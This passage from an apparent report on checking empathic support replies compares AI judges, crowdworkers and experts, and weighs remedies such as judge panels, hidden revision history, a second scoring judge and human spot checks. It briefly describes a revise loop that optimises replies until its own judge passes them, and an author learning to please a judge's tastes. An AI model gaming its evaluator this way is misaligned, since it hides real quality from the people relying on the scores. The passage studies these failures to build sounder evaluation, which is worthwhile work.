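The AI judge was about as reliable as the experts at spotting questions and unrequested advice, which show clearly in the text. It was far less reliable at spotting dismissal, one of the faults a support system most needs to catch. Good average reliability can hide such a weakness, so designers should check each facet separately.

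Crowdworkers also had trouble recognizing dismissal. One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's problem as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than experts did on six of nine questions (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). This may be only because crowdworkers and support-seekers both rate generously. Even so, a judge that matches trained experts may be a poor guide to how a reply felt to the person who received it.

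Ordinary readers generally like what language models write. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), outside raters scored the empathy of replies to 101 Reddit posts. Replies by people with a psychology background averaged 3.71, while those by each of three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. A formulaic reply can score well every time because raters see each reply on its own. Someone who gets the same pattern of sympathy ten times in one evening may like it less.

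An AI judge can also be useless for choosing between replies if it gives nearly all of them top scores. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese conversations with medical patients, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dialogues by an OpenAI model averages of 4.97 to 5 out of 5 on all seven criteria. Human scores correlated with the AI judge's for most of the other models, but not for this one. That may be because the scores hardly varied, and a correlation needs variation. A critique-and-revise loop with this judge would have accepted almost all of that model's replies without revision.

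Wang and colleagues' annotators, who preferred most of the revised replies, were also outside readers imagining themselves in distress. Their preference is evidence of how the text comes across. Whether the text helps depends partly on the rest of the conversation, which ratings of single replies don't cover. Gentle questions may be right for the first three replies and frustrating by the eighth, when the person wants to know what to do. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement could also build up over several turns, but they studied only first replies.

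### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Random error | Missing facet | Shared blind spot | Judge's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different judge in the loop | Only if it is more accurate | No | Partly | Replaces one taste with another |
| Hiding the history from the judge | No | No | No | Probably helps |
| A second judge, for scoring only | Corrects the measured rate | Only with new facets | If its errors differ | Reveals it |
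| Human spot checks | Measure it | If raters know what to look for | Reveal it | Reveal it |

Using a different model as the judge removes direct self-preference, but the two models may still share blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often make the same mistakes, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that a slightly stronger judge from the same family adds little. A panel may do better. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a vote among judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some self-preference remained. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and, to a lesser extent, from mixing families.

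Hiding the revision history from the judge has almost no downside. The judge should see the person's conversation and the current reply, but no earlier drafts, critiques or scores. It also makes sense to hide who wrote the reply, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a judge in either direction. The evidence for hiding history is less direct than it looks, though, because Pan and colleagues' offline judge only scored the essays. If it had also steered the revisions, the author might have learned to satisfy the judge's preferences instead.

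A second judge that only scores the final replies doesn't improve any of them, but it gives a fairer measurement. Suppose it has the same 10% error rate as the first judge and its errors are independent. In the example, it would pass 66% of the drafts and 79.4% of the final replies. That is lower than the true 86.8%, because random errors pull high rates down, but a simple formula corrects it. If s is the share of replies that the judge passes, a the share of good replies it rejects and b the share of bad replies it accepts, the true share of good replies is

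q = (s − b) / (1 − a − b).

With s = 0.794 and both error rates at 0.10, q is 0.868. The same correction doesn't work on the loop's own pass rate of s = 0.915, where it gives an impossible q of 1.02. The loop kept revising replies until its judge passed them, so the judge's errors are no longer a random sample. The second judge loses its value in a similar way if developers keep adjusting the loop until that judge's scores improve.

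Human spot checks are the only one of these remedies that can help with all four causes, and the formula depends on them for the values of a and b. The sample must include rejected replies as well as accepted ones, and it must be fairly large. In the example, about 6% of the accepted replies are bad. If a rater reads 100 of them and finds six bad ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 12%.

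The best choice of raters depends on the question. Clinically trained people are better at spotting endorsement or dismissal, while only users can report whether they felt understood. Raters should compare the first draft with the final reply, without knowing which is which, to detect the influence of the AI judge's preferences. They should also read some whole conversations, since a formula that seems warm in one reply may be recognizable as a formula only after several.
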